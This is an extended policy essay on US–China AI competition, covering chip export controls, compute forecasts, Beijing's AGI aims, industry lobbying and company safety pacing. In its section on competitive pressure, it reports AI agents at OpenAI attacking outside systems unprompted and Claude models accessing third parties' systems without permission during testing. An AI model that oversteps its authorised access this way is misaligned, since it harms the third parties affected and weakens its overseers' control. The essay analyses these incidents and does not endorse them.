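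Efficiency gains can only partly make up for a shortage of compute, though critics of export controls usually cite DeepSeek's success with far less of it. Moonshot's Attention Residuals technique reportedly makes training about 25 per cent more efficient with very little overhead. To make up for a sevenfold shortage, Chinese developers would need to combine about nine such improvements that American companies had not copied.

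DeepSeek is also weaker evidence about the effect of strict controls than people often assume, because the early controls were loose. In 2024 Huawei made about 200,000 Ascend 910B chips, while Nvidia legally delivered roughly a million chips to China, mostly H800s and H20s, according to Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute*. Huawei overtook Nvidia as the main source of Chinese-owned compute only recently, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer*, which doesn't count smuggled or rented chips.

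Export controls seem more likely to have kept China from catching up than to have failed, given what Chinese executives say and how hard their companies have worked to get American chips. The gap between the best American and Chinese models is narrow, which could mean the controls didn't work, but smuggled chips, rented chips and distillation could also explain why it isn't wider. Nobody has a good estimate of how many months the controls have added to the American lead, and it could be very few.

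The controls have had a clearer effect on how widely China can use AI. Beijing wants AI devices, agents and applications to reach 70 per cent penetration across the economy and government by 2027. Agents that work for hours on a task need a lot of compute each time, which will be expensive for a country short of chips. The shortage also leaves Chinese cloud companies with little to sell abroad. Huawei tried to export small numbers of Ascend chips to the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Malaysia, but Rhodium Group writes that the efforts fizzled under the threat of an American backlash.

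American chips abroad do not always promote American AI, though. Bresnick (2026) points out in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models* that foreign data centres built with American hardware can help Chinese models spread. A Brazilian company can run Qwen on Nvidia chips, and the new limit on renting would not stop it, because the customer isn't Chinese.

### The case that controls help Huawei

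Critics argue that the controls force China to build an industry it would otherwise have neglected. The Cipher Brief's *Export Controls Backfire* accepts that the controls bought time but says they also promoted Chinese self-reliance and new designs that need less hardware. Huang has long argued that if Chinese developers used American chips, they would stay dependent on American technology, which would give Washington bargaining power.

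There is evidence that China's chip industry has grown behind the controls. Excluding lithography machines, sales in China by the five leading foreign makers of chipmaking equipment have fallen by about 3 per cent a year since mid-2024, while sales by the top five Chinese makers have grown by 36 per cent. CXMT's share of the world's capacity for ordinary computer memory rose from 10 to over 16 per cent in about two years. YMTC, which makes storage chips, was badly hurt when the United States put it on the Entity List in 2022. It responded by buying more Chinese machines, which reportedly now make up over half of its equipment, and has recovered to 13 per cent of the world market.

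Past predictions should also make supporters of the controls more cautious. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025), which compares today's controls with the West's Cold War limits on technology for the Soviet bloc, cites commentators who called the first Trump administration's sanctions on Huawei a "lethal blow". But Huawei is now China's most important maker of AI chips.

But Beijing wanted self-reliance long before October 2022. It set up its first large state fund for chipmaking in 2014, and it restricted the H200 even when Washington was willing to allow its sale. Selling more chips would therefore probably not persuade the Chinese government to stop supporting Huawei, but it might lead Chinese companies, which often prefer Nvidia, to buy fewer of Huawei's Ascend chips. That would slow Huawei somewhat but give Chinese developers more compute immediately.

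The argument about leverage depends on how China gets the compute. Washington can refuse to sell more chips, but chips already in China will keep working for years. If a Chinese company rents chips from Amazon or Microsoft instead, Washington could cut off its access the same day. Someone who wants China to depend on American technology should therefore prefer renting chips to Chinese companies over selling them, provided that American companies own the data centres and know who their customers are.

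Controls can also provoke retaliation. China dominates the supply of several minerals that chipmakers need, and new rare-earth mines elsewhere take about eight years to open. If Congress passed the MATCH Act, China could restrict tungsten, molybdenum or certain magnets. For now Beijing is holding back. In November it extended a pause on its curbs on gallium, germanium and antimony while it waited to see how strictly Washington enforced the new chip rules, according to The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* (2026).

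Asia Society's *Rethinking the “Small Yard, High Fence”* fairly presents both sides. Advocates of export controls think limiting China's access to compute is prudent even at a high economic cost, while critics doubt that the security gains are clear enough to justify that cost. As with Amodei's case for withholding chips, much depends on when the most important advances in AI come. If they come only in the late 2030s, the United States may have used its leverage early and helped to create a serious competitor.

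### Rhodium's two scenarios

In December 2026 Rhodium Group estimated how two American policies would change the ratio of compute installed in the United States to compute available to Chinese companies, including what they rent abroad.

Under strict enforcement, Washington blocks remote access and smuggling and withdraws the H200 licences. Under a transactional policy, Trump makes deals with Beijing and lets Chinese companies rent American chips, but only from large American cloud companies. Each policy has two possible results for 2030, depending on how quickly China expands its own chip production.

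| Policy | Ratio in 2027 | 2030, if Chinese production grows slowly | 2030, if it grows quickly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict enforcement | 12 to 1 | 17 to 1 | 5 to 1 |
| Transactional | 7 to 1 | 5 to 1 | 3 to 1 |

Strict enforcement would double the US advantage in 2027, from 6:1 to 12:1. By 2030, however, the advantage would depend as much on China's chipmakers as on American policy. It would be 5:1 if the United States enforces the rules strictly and China's chipmakers do well, or if it makes deals and they do badly.

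Suppose the self-reliance objection is right, and strict enforcement makes Chinese chipmakers succeed when they would otherwise have grown slowly. The benefit to the United States would be gone by 2030, but enforcement would still give it a much larger advantage in 2027 and probably for a year or two afterwards. On grounds of compute alone, the transactional policy is preferable only if enforcement greatly speeds up Chinese production and the years before 2030 are not the decisive ones. The first condition is doubtful, because China's main obstacles are chipmaking machines and memory, which it already has strong reasons to develop. Washington could also slow production directly by restricting the machines.

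Rhodium thinks the most likely result is a muddle between the two policies, because fear of Chinese retaliation and changes in who has influence at the White House keep the United States from committing to either. Both policies require the United States to stop smuggling and unregulated chip rentals. Otherwise, a Chinese company that could get chips through a firm like Megaspeed would have little reason to rent them from Microsoft under American supervision. Anthropic wants strict enforcement also because it thinks America can safely slow its development only if China slows down too.

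For a rough illustration, a compute ratio can be converted into a lead in months by assuming that each country's compute triples every year. At 6 to 1, China would be about 20 months behind the United States in compute. At 12 to 1, it would be about 27 months behind, so doubling the ratio adds between seven and eight months. Even if the lead in model quality grew by the same amount, a six-month lead would become about 14 months, near the bottom of the 12 to 24 months that Anthropic wants. The effect would probably be smaller in practice, because Chinese developers already do much better than their compute alone would suggest.

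### What 2027 could settle

Forecasters expect the gap between models to widen, but not by that much. In *AI: China's Growing US Tech Eclipse*, Parekh (2026) expects it to grow from 3–6 months to 9 months as Washington and the American laboratories restrict smuggling, renting and distillation at the same time. That matches Ahmed's upper figure, but the two articles appeared two days apart, so they may not be independent.

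The 17 February deadline is the first real test of the rule. If it works, data centres in Malaysia and Thailand will drop Chinese customers or apply for licences, and the flow of expensive servers into China will fall well below the $11 billion that SemiAnalysis found in 2026. If the servers start arriving from other countries at the same prices, China's supply will not have changed much, and the later performance of its models will be little evidence of what strict controls do.

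If the supply does fall and compute matters as much as Liang says, Chinese developers should release major models less often, and the gap should grow to nine months or more by the end of 2027. The average over the whole year would be the best measure of the gap. If China lost most of its foreign compute but its models stayed only five or six months behind, that would be strong evidence that the controls matter less than their supporters believe.

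The self-reliance argument can be tested separately, by Chinese chip output in 2027. Output close to 6 million Ascend chips, with CXMT supplying most of the memory, would show that China was escaping the bottleneck years ahead of Epoch AI's forecast. Output near 1.2 million would suggest that the bottleneck still limited production. Both sides could be partly right if Chinese models fall further behind in 2027 while Chinese chipmakers prepare to catch up by 2030.

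The effects of fewer chips and less distillation will be hard to separate, because American companies and officials restricted both in the same autumn. ByteDance may offer a clue, since it reportedly does not distil its rivals' models. If it falls behind as quickly as Moonshot and Alibaba, a lack of chips is the likelier cause. If only Moonshot and Alibaba fall behind, they probably depended on Claude more than they admitted, although ByteDance's greater wealth could also explain the difference.

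## Whether China is racing, and how the belief took hold

The argument that the United States must lead assumes that China can build very powerful AI and will try to. Chinese models are only months behind the best American ones, so China's ability is no longer much in doubt. Its intention is harder to establish, because "China" can mean a company such as DeepSeek or the leadership of the Communist Party. A company can aim at AGI even if its government doesn't care about AGI, and a government can want AI in every factory without trying to build a superintelligence. A government that is not racing today might also start if it came to believe that a rival was about to dominate it.

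### What Chinese companies want

Some of China's leading developers openly say that they want to build AGI. *Wuhan's AI Development*, a study from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, reports that DeepSeek is one of them. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, went further in September 2025, calling AGI a certainty and artificial superintelligence "the ultimate goal", as quoted in the Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy*.

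Brookings treats Wu and DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, as exceptions. Other Chinese developers talk less about AGI and compete more on efficiency, adoption and putting AI into machines. They also disagree about how to reach AGI. Zhu Songchun, who leads the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, doubts that ever larger language models will achieve it. He and Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, think AGI will need a body that can act in the physical world. This variety worries CSET because a Chinese laboratory might reach AGI by a route that needs less compute.

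Chinese companies have put far less money into building advanced AI than American companies have. Z.ai raised about $2 billion from investors and its stock market listing, while Microsoft alone put $13 billion into OpenAI, according to *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, an investigation by Transformer, a publication that covers AI policy. In Luong's comparison of the largest known training runs of 2025, xAI's Grok 4 took about 33 times as many calculations as Alibaba's Qwen3-Max.

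These gaps show what Chinese companies can afford, which may be much less than they want to spend. Liang has told investors that DeepSeek is short of compute, and he would presumably train larger models if he had more. So at least two of China's most important developers are trying to build AGI with a fraction of the American resources.

### What Beijing has put in writing

China's main AI policy is the State Council's *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (2025), which sets targets for adoption. It covers farming, elder care, city planning and much else. For models, it calls for more efficient training methods and research along several technical paths. The publication Transformer found no mention of AGI or superintelligence in it.

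The 15th Five-Year Plan, which China's legislature adopted in March 2026, mentions something like AGI. In Euclera's translation, the plan promotes work on AI agents, robots and swarms, "while actively exploring pathways towards general AI". An online post, *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan*, complained that this was less than half a sentence in a 140-page document. *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), which examines all 30 mentions of AI in the plan, calls this the first appearance of "general AI" in a major national policy document since a brief mention at a Politburo study session in 2023. It interprets "exploring pathways" as implying neither a near date nor confidence in any one method.

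The planners may not even have meant AGI. The Chinese phrase, 通用人工智能, puts "general" before "artificial", and Luong says that in Chinese documents it means broadly capable AI, without human intelligence as the standard. A commenter on the online post made the same point and added that the phrase had been in Chinese AI plans since 2017. Another replied that a Five-Year Plan matters more than those earlier plans because it sets the country's top priorities and usually affects promotions. Some Chinese writers do use the phrase in the stronger sense, including in one text translated by the newsletter High Capacity, which equates it with "strong AI" that can generalise as people do. Officials could therefore claim to be carrying out the plan whether they want a useful all-purpose model or a machine with a human mind.

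The plan's 20 main indicators include grain production, air pollution and nursery places, but none measures how capable Chinese AI is. The closest is the share of the economy that comes from core digital industries, which the plan aims to raise from 10.5 per cent in 2024 to 12.5 per cent in 2030. The plan also aims for spending on research of all kinds to grow by more than 7 per cent a year, after growing by 9.1 per cent in 2025. None of this looks like a crash programme, although a government might leave a secret one out of a public plan.

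The planners' call for feasibility studies for "ultra-large-scale intelligent computing clusters" deserves more attention than the half-sentence on general AI. Transformer argues that a serious state effort to build AGI would require the government to pool the country's compute, and finds no concerted move to do so. A giant national cluster could be the start of such a move, or it could just be a cheaper way to serve Chinese businesses. A feasibility study also doesn't commit anyone to building one.

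In the *People's Daily*, the party newspaper, Chinese economic planners have compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet. The comparison suggests they see AI more as a technology that helps whoever uses it widely than as a weapon that helps whoever gets it first. Chan (2026) reads Beijing's aims the same way in *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*. But Beijing is less relaxed about AI than the comparison with electricity can suggest. Arcesati writes in *China’s next five-year bet on AI* that Beijing sees AI as "unlike any other general-purpose technology".

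### The evidence that the state is racing

The Jamestown Foundation, a Washington think tank, argues that China is pursuing both adoption and AGI. It describes a "new national system" in which the state builds computing centres, funds research and competitions, and sets standards, while companies such as Alibaba and ByteDance turn breakthroughs into products. On this view, Beijing is pursuing AGI through the companies and does not need a separate project. CSET also says the national government shares DeepSeek's goal of building AGI.

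Jamestown relies partly on Wu's speech as evidence of what the party wants. This is weak evidence, because a chief executive has customers and investors to impress. But Alibaba has learned what happens to companies that displease Beijing, so Wu is unlikely to have announced a goal he knew the leadership opposed. His speech is good evidence that Beijing tolerates the pursuit of superintelligence, but not that Beijing has adopted it as policy.

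Supporters of the American case also point to Chinese state funding. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* cites the state-owned Bank of China's announcement of 1 trillion yuan, about $140 billion, for AI. That is a large sum, but four American companies announced more than four times as much for 2026 alone. The figure also doesn't show whether the money is for AGI or for factory robots.

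China's military plans are clearer. Janes, a defence publisher, reports that the Five-Year Plan prioritises "intelligentised" warfare, with an emphasis on AI and on unmanned and autonomous systems. Together with the army's purchases of DeepSeek models, this is convincing evidence that China wants AI for its armed forces. It is much weaker evidence of a race to superintelligence, because an army can want better drones without expecting anyone to build it. The DeepSeek purchases alone make it hard to accept the technology analyst Paul Triolo's claim, in The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, that China's leading developers have "little or no links" to the military.

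Beijing has also tightened its hold on AI companies and researchers. In April 2026 it blocked Meta's purchase of Manus, an AI company that started in China (Zhang, 2026). It has told the country's AI leaders to avoid travelling to the United States, according to a Reuters report cited in *The three main doctrines*. A government might do these things because it was preparing for a race, or because it had watched Washington restrict its chip supply for several years and wanted to keep what it had.

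Rendall and colleagues point out that neither country has yet imposed the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race. The Chinese companies Moonshot and DeepSeek let anyone download their best models. The Chinese government would probably stop them if it believed that the first superintelligence would be decisive.

In October 2026 Rendall and colleagues judged that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence". They limit the claim to how China talks and behaves in public, and it seems right on the public record. The government wants to lead in AI generally and is keeping the option of AGI open, while a few companies are pursuing AGI in earnest.

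A supporter of American leadership can reply that the United States would still have reason to stay ahead, because if DeepSeek built AGI next year, the Chinese Communist Party could take control of it even if no plan had called for it. This is a good reply, but it justifies less hurry than the original premise. A company short of chips and partly dependent on American models is a slower rival than a state that has put its whole economy behind the effort, so an American pause would be less likely to give the company the lead.

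### The case that the race is an American story

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, makes the fullest case against the premise that China is racing. In The Wire China's *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence — but U.S. companies are* (2025), he argues that Beijing's strategy serves long-term economic development and that it is Silicon Valley that is obsessed with superintelligence. Elsewhere he writes that the story of a Chinese race for superintelligence and lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". *The three main doctrines* supports this view by quoting the claim that the real race to AGI is mostly between American companies.

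He has long worried about such talk. A 2018 paper he wrote with Stephen Cave warned that the story of a race creates dangers beyond those of an actual race. *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019) cited that paper and agreed about the danger, but held that in practice an AI race had "long since established itself".

Ó hÉigeartaigh's case is strong on superintelligence and dominance, since no known Chinese government document sets out such a goal. It is weaker if "race" means competition to lead the world in AI, because China's State Council itself announced in 2017 that it wanted the country to be a world leader in AI by 2030. Wu's speech, which came within weeks of the Wire China article, also counts against the claim that superintelligence is only an American ambition.

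### How the idea took hold in Washington

China's 2017 plan alarmed American defence circles, and some companies quickly used that alarm to their advantage. That year, according to a *New Yorker* report cited by Transformer, Sam Altman of OpenAI warned people in American intelligence about a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said his company would need billions of dollars of public money to compete with it. One official later concluded that the warning was "just being used as a sales pitch". In 2018, while testifying to senators about a scandal over Facebook users' data, Mark Zuckerberg said that limits on technologies such as facial recognition could cause America to fall behind Chinese competitors.

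The idea gained official standing in 2021, when the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, chaired by Eric Schmidt and with many members from industry, warned that the United States was not prepared for Chinese competition. The commission recommended five times as much Pentagon spending on AI, closer ties between the military and AI companies, and tighter controls on chipmaking machines. The Pentagon's request for AI funding rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024.

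Some of the people who then shaped the Biden administration's export controls had thought about advanced AI for years. Jason Matheny had researched existential risk at Oxford and served on the commission. He, Tarun Chhabra and Ben Buchanan were among several officials whose careers had overlapped at CSET and the White House science office. According to Triolo, AI safety researchers had proposed controlling compute to keep dangerous AI from anyone who might misuse it, but in 2021 and 2022 the concern narrowed to China.

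After ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, the belief spread among these officials that AGI would come soon, arrive suddenly, and give a lasting advantage to whoever had it first. This turned a general worry about Chinese technology into a race to reach AGI first. Axios reporters wrote in January 2025 that every private conversation with Biden's senior officials had come back to China, although in public the same officials also talked about ethics, misinformation and jobs.

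In November 2024, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. Katzke and Futerman wrote two months later that the proposal had not yet had much influence on policy, and that most of Washington still wanted a general technological advantage over China.

President Trump kept the word "race" but changed what it meant. *Winning the Race*, his AI Action Plan of July 2025, opens by declaring a race for "global dominance" in AI. Yet Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser, called the idea that AGI is imminent a harmful distraction. David Sacks, then in charge of AI policy at the White House, defined victory as a world that runs on American technology. If winning means selling the most chips and software, selling chips to China can be part of winning. Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies* (2025) describes how angry this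 made national security experts, who had understood the race differently. Rendall and colleagues take the chip sales as a sign that even Washington has not consistently behaved as if it were racing.

Companies used the same argument to support a wide range of policies, including conflicting ones. A website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz said that SB 1047, a California bill that would have required safety tests of powerful models, would "let China take the lead on AI". A group funded by Meta opposed state AI laws on similar grounds and ran advertisements about protecting America's "competitive edge". OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its comments on the Action Plan and cited it in support of every proposal, including looser copyright rules for training data. Anthropic and Nvidia disagreed about whether chip controls should be stricter or looser, with Anthropic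 favoring stricter ones, but both gave beating China as their reason.

### What the lobbying record proves

Transformer drew much of its investigation from *When the Chips Are Down*, an April 2026 paper about technology companies as "power brokers" in the race. The investigation's reporter wrote the paper with Ó hÉigeartaigh, Coleman Snell and Transformer's editor, Shakeel Hashim. Rendall and colleagues also cite the paper, along with Ó hÉigeartaigh's other work. The agreement among these sources therefore carries less weight than if they had reached it independently.

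There is solid evidence that companies told officials about a race with China, asked for things that would benefit them, and often got them. It consists of testimony, advertisements, government contracts, campaign donations and job histories, most of which anyone can check. Scale AI, for example, whose chief executive warned a House subcommittee that China was outspending America on AI, won a $249 million defence contract in 2022.

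Transformer is more cautious about the inference that the companies' story shaped policy, writing that a group of technology leaders, investors and foundations "appear to have shaped" the Biden administration's thinking. Officials might have reached the same view without lobbying, since they could read the 2017 plan and already saw China as a military rival. Anthropic and Nvidia also wanted opposite policies, so the companies cannot all have got their way. It seems more likely that lobbyists chose the argument because it already worked in Washington, and that repeating it made it harder to question.

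Transformer discloses that its main funder is Coefficient Giving, the foundation formerly called Open Philanthropy. The foundation also funded CSET and RAND, two of the organisations that Transformer says influenced Biden's officials. The investigation is more believable because it criticises organisations close to its own funder.

### The missile gap

A mistaken belief in a race can start a real one. In October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, on a rocket designed to carry a nuclear warhead to America. American intelligence analysts estimated that the Soviets might have hundreds of long-range missiles by the early 1960s. Nikita Khrushchev encouraged the fear by boasting that his factories turned out missiles like sausages. Senator John F. Kennedy ran for president in 1960 promising to close the "missile gap".

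The missile gap was in America's favour. By September 1961, satellite photographs had led analysts to cut their estimate of Soviet long-range missile launchers to between 10 and 25, and the true number was probably about four. Kennedy had already begun to expand America's missile forces, which came to include 1,000 Minuteman missiles. Soviet leaders knew that they were far behind and that Washington knew it. In 1962 the Soviet Union put shorter-range missiles in Cuba, and by about 1970 it had more long-range missiles than the United States. America's mistaken belief in a Soviet build-up helped to cause a real one, though it was not the only cause.

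The mistake persisted because of secrecy. President Eisenhower doubted the missile gap, partly because of photographs from U-2 spy planes, but he could not publish the evidence without admitting to the flights. The air force, missile manufacturers and opposition politicians also stood to gain from the higher estimates. Rendall and colleagues see a similar pattern in AI, where the companies that know most about the technology also profit from fear of a rival.

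The comparison with AI is imperfect because Khrushchev exaggerated his strength, whereas Beijing's public documents play down any interest in superintelligence. Beijing may mean what it says, or it may hope to catch up unnoticed. Secrecy can hide progress as well as restraint. In July 1949, American intelligence thought the Soviets would most likely have their first atomic bomb in mid-1953, but they tested one the following month.

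Americans can't tell from reading Chinese plans whether China has a secret superintelligence project. The Chinese have the same difficulty with American companies, which keep some of their best models private and work more and more closely with the US government. Each side has to guess, and the more the other hides, the more natural it is to assume the worst.

### Would Beijing race if provoked?

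Rendall and colleagues think American talk of a race could push China into one. A little direct evidence of how this might work comes from Samm Sacks, a researcher at the think tank New America, who was at an AI conference in Shanghai when Trump's Action Plan came out. A Chinese participant at one meeting there said that the plan's opening line about global dominance made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails. That is one person's remark, but it is easy to believe, because a Chinese official who proposes caution has to explain why the Americans would be cautious too.

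Triolo is sure that officials in Beijing know the American theory of a decisive advantage, but he doubts they have thought through what it would mean for them. If he is right, they might change their minds quickly. An American announcement that AI had begun to improve itself without human help would probably persuade them faster than speeches would.

The complaint about rhetoric is also weaker if China would start racing as soon as American AI became impressive enough, as Aschenbrenner predicted, because softer language in Washington would only delay the race. Chipmaking, the closest precedent, supports both views. Beijing wanted self-reliance before the American export controls, but Chinese chipmakers pursued it much harder afterwards.

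A late start would also be hard. Beijing could commandeer electricity, money and researchers within months, but it could not get many more advanced chips that quickly, because China cannot yet make them in large numbers. Its quickest option would be to take the chips its companies already have and give them to one project. Alibaba, ByteDance and their customers would notice at once, so even a secretive government would struggle to hide the move.

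## How companies and governments have acted under competitive pressure

Neither the US nor the Chinese government has pooled its country's chips for a single project, so the best evidence of how a race affects safety is how companies and officials ordinarily behave. They face competition both between companies and between countries, and American law can restrain only the competition between companies. If companies neglect safety to compete with each other, Congress could address that without China's agreement.

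### Citing China against safety rules

Opponents of SB 1047, California's AI safety bill, warned that it would help China, but it is hard to show that this argument changed the result. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in 2024, but his main stated objection was that it regulated models by size and cost, regardless of how they were used. A year later he signed SB 53, a milder law that requires the largest developers to disclose their safety policies and protects employees who report violations.

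The federal record is less clear. O'Brien (2026), in *Trump killed his own AI order*, reports that President Trump postponed a signing ceremony in May because of concerns about an AI oversight policy, then signed an order on the subject less than two weeks later. According to Nolan (2026), officials had a framework for evaluating new models by August but would not publish it. Representative Lori Trahan, who co-sponsored a bill to have a civilian agency evaluate models, wanted the rules to be public and open to question. While the rules stay secret, outsiders can't tell whether fear of China has weakened the tests.

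In *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, published on Astral Codex Ten, the blogger Scott Alexander estimated how much safety rules would set America back in the race. He considered the rules under discussion in 2025, which mostly required companies to test their models for dangerous abilities and disclose the results. Two nonprofits already did similar tests for about $5 million and $15 million a year, so he allowed $25 million for a company like OpenAI. He expected OpenAI's next big model to cost at least $25 billion to train, which makes the testing about a thousandth of the total. People at AI companies told him that staff time and delay would cost more than the tests, and suggested 1 per cent. He added another 1 per cent for the next round of demands, such as outside audits.

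On those figures, safety rules that cost 2 per cent would shrink a tenfold American advantage in compute to about 9.8-fold. Alexander equates a tenfold advantage with a lead of one to two years, so the rules would set America back by three to six days. Chip policy matters far more. He cites a projection that America would add 31 times as much compute as China in 2026 if nobody smuggled chips, 10 times if smuggling continued, and only about twice as much if Washington allowed large sales to China. Yet David Sacks, then a White House adviser, supported chip exports even though he opposed safety rules because of the race with China.

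Alexander's calculation is a good answer to the claim that testing and disclosure would let China win the race, but it doesn't settle whether America can deliberately slow down without losing. A two-month wait before each new model could be used in research would be ten to twenty times as long as the delay Alexander calculated.

### What competition has done to safety practice

Some companies' safety policies allow for changes in response to what rivals do. OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework lets the company adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised to announce any such change and to check that it would not meaningfully increase the risk of severe harm. Anthropic's 2024 Responsible Scaling Policy similarly allowed the company to relax its safeguards if another developer passed a dangerous threshold without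 proper ones, on the grounds that Anthropic's models would then add little to the total risk. Anthropic would also have to acknowledge how dangerous AI had become and press the US government to regulate it.

Neither clause depends on the rival being Chinese. The reasoning is sensible for one company, but if every developer adopted it, the least careful one could lower the standard for all of them. The clauses show that companies expect competition to limit how careful they can be, but not that any company has lowered its standards.

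More direct evidence comes from the summer of 2026, when OpenAI's agents attacked outside computer systems without being asked to, including those of the AI company Hugging Face. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes a *New York Times* report that OpenAI's executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months earlier. The report appeared in September, halfway through an event at which OpenAI was launching more independent AI products. The same day, its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company would delay its stock market listing until it could make confident decisions about safety, although it was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors.

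Other companies had milder incidents. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) says that Anthropic reported four cases in which Claude models got into third parties' systems without permission during testing, and that Meta disclosed an incident of its own. These incidents don't prove that haste was to blame, since a company with no competitors can also make mistakes. Ignored warnings at a company hurrying to launch products are stronger evidence of that. If competition was the cause, the most important competitors were probably American, because OpenAI was losing ground to Anthropic while the best Chinese models were still months behind.

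Chinese developers have a worse record on preventing misuse, as the figures given earlier show (3 of 13 laboratories publishing safety evaluations, and 94 against 8 per cent compliance with malicious requests). Anthropic reports that none of the 13 had published tests of whether their models would help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. An independent assessment in April 2026 found that Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 was far less likely than American frontier models to refuse requests in those areas.

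Chinese laboratories have less money and compute to spare for testing, they compete fiercely with one another, and their government's rules focus closely on political content. Any of these could explain the difference, so it is not enough to conclude that the race has made them reckless.

Models from American developers are clearly better at refusing harmful requests, but that doesn't show that these developers are better at controlling their own systems, which matters more to someone worried about superintelligence. All the incidents described above happened at American companies, though this may be because those companies have the most capable agents and disclose more. A laboratory that publishes no safety evaluations probably wouldn't announce that one of its models had escaped a test.

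### Amodei's case for pacing

Premise 6 of the argument for American leadership is that a comfortable lead would give the leader time to make its AI safe. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), published on 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive asked the industry to start using that time. Under his version of *pacing*, a deliberate slowdown, companies would keep training models but take enough time to align and safeguard them, and outsiders would confirm that they had.

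He gave two reasons for changing his mind. Progress had become drastically faster since about the summer because AI was helping to build its successors, and the incident at OpenAI had convinced him that a more capable system, equally out of control, could cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage within 6 to 12 months. He had thought a slowdown made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to reveal much about the dangers. By 2026 researchers could learn a great deal from them, and he believed an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

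The plan has three steps, which need not happen strictly in order. First, each leading company gives outside evaluators the same access as its employees. Second, companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on speed. They would need government help to do this because some agreements between competitors raise legal problems. Third, democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, as far as they can verify compliance.

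Many people in the industry supported restraint. More than 1,100 AI workers had already signed a letter asking Washington to help develop the tools for an international slowdown, and OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it, according to headlines collected by The AI Daily Brief. Parekh (2026) writes in *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* that Altman, Elon Musk, Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and Microsoft's Satya Nadella backed Amodei's essay within hours. Nvidia's Jensen Huang disagreed, and Washington called it a hoax. Companies can safely endorse a slowdown that applies to everyone, so their support is weak evidence that any of them would slow down first.

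Anthropic then slowed down a little. On 30 November Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which proposed a law for companies at or near the frontier. The law would require them to assess the risks whenever they began training a new model or using one internally. Government or licensed testers could block a model's training as well as its release, and evaluators would work inside the companies. Under a speed limit, companies would have to wait before using each much stronger model to improve the next. They also could not exceed certain capability levels without matching gains in safety and security.

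The speed limit is aimed at full recursive self-improvement. Anthropic immediately adopted a version with a short delay. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, the company will not use that model for research meant to make future models more capable, though safety and security researchers can use it. AI Futures Project had suggested a much longer delay.

| Proposal | Wait before a new model can help build more capable ones | Status |
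|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's own rule | 14 days | In force, but voluntary |
| Amodei's proposed law | 60 to 90 days | Proposal |
| AI Futures Project | About 9 months | Proposal |

A fixed wait slows development proportionally more when AI is improving itself faster. Suppose each model takes 90 days to produce the next, and the work cannot start until the wait is over. A 14-day wait makes the cycle 16 per cent longer, and a 90-day wait doubles it. If AI later shortened the work to 30 days, the 14-day wait would make the cycle 47 per cent longer, and the 90-day wait would make it four times as long. AI Futures Project points out that people who doubt AI will improve itself quickly should therefore object less to such a rule. The real effect would be smaller than in this example, because companies could keep working with older models during the wait.

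### How much of its lead Anthropic spent

Anthropic's other steps were probably bigger sacrifices than the 14-day wait. It delayed the main stage of training for its next model from November to January at the earliest, to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights from theft. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage in which Amodei says no safety incident prompted the delay. The company also paused general releases of new frontier models until it had better safeguards against misuse. Dozens of technical staff had moved from capability work to alignment, security and safeguards, and over 100 more, including several of the most senior, were following.

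Amodei considers six weeks substantial because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and their models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. Six weeks is 12 to 23 per cent of a 6-to-12-month lead. If Anthropic was three months ahead of its American competitors, it gave up about half that lead.

This is real evidence for premise 6. In the simulation games described earlier, no team ready to deploy its most advanced AI chose to wait. Here a leading company did, well before anyone had the two-year lead that Aschenbrenner and Amodei once used as an example. Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that Anthropic had also held back its first version of Claude for roughly six months because it wasn't sure the model was safe.

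Anthropic's delay shows that a company can sometimes put safety ahead of beating its American rivals. But the premise is about one country's lead over another. When Anthropic waits and OpenAI and Google don't, America's best models still arrive more or less on time, and the US lead over China barely changes. Nothing has yet tested whether the United States would knowingly let China get closer for the sake of safety.

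The delay was also short, and Anthropic calls its new measures experiments, not permanent commitments. Parekh reports that its shares rose by about 8 per cent in early trading after the announcement. Investors apparently did not expect caution to ruin the company, though one morning's price is weak evidence. Waiting might become more expensive if a rival released a much better model in the meantime.

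In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) says Anthropic sometimes accepts a near-term disadvantage to do the right thing and sometimes doesn't. He objects more strongly to its "race to the top" strategy, in which it builds leading models carefully and shames or tempts others into copying its precautions. Amodei admits that being in front also speeds up the whole field, and that the strategy would still work to some extent from second place. Mowshowitz thinks even Anthropic's precautions are woefully inadequate. If he is right, getting others to copy them doesn't justify speeding up the field.

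### Who should set the pace

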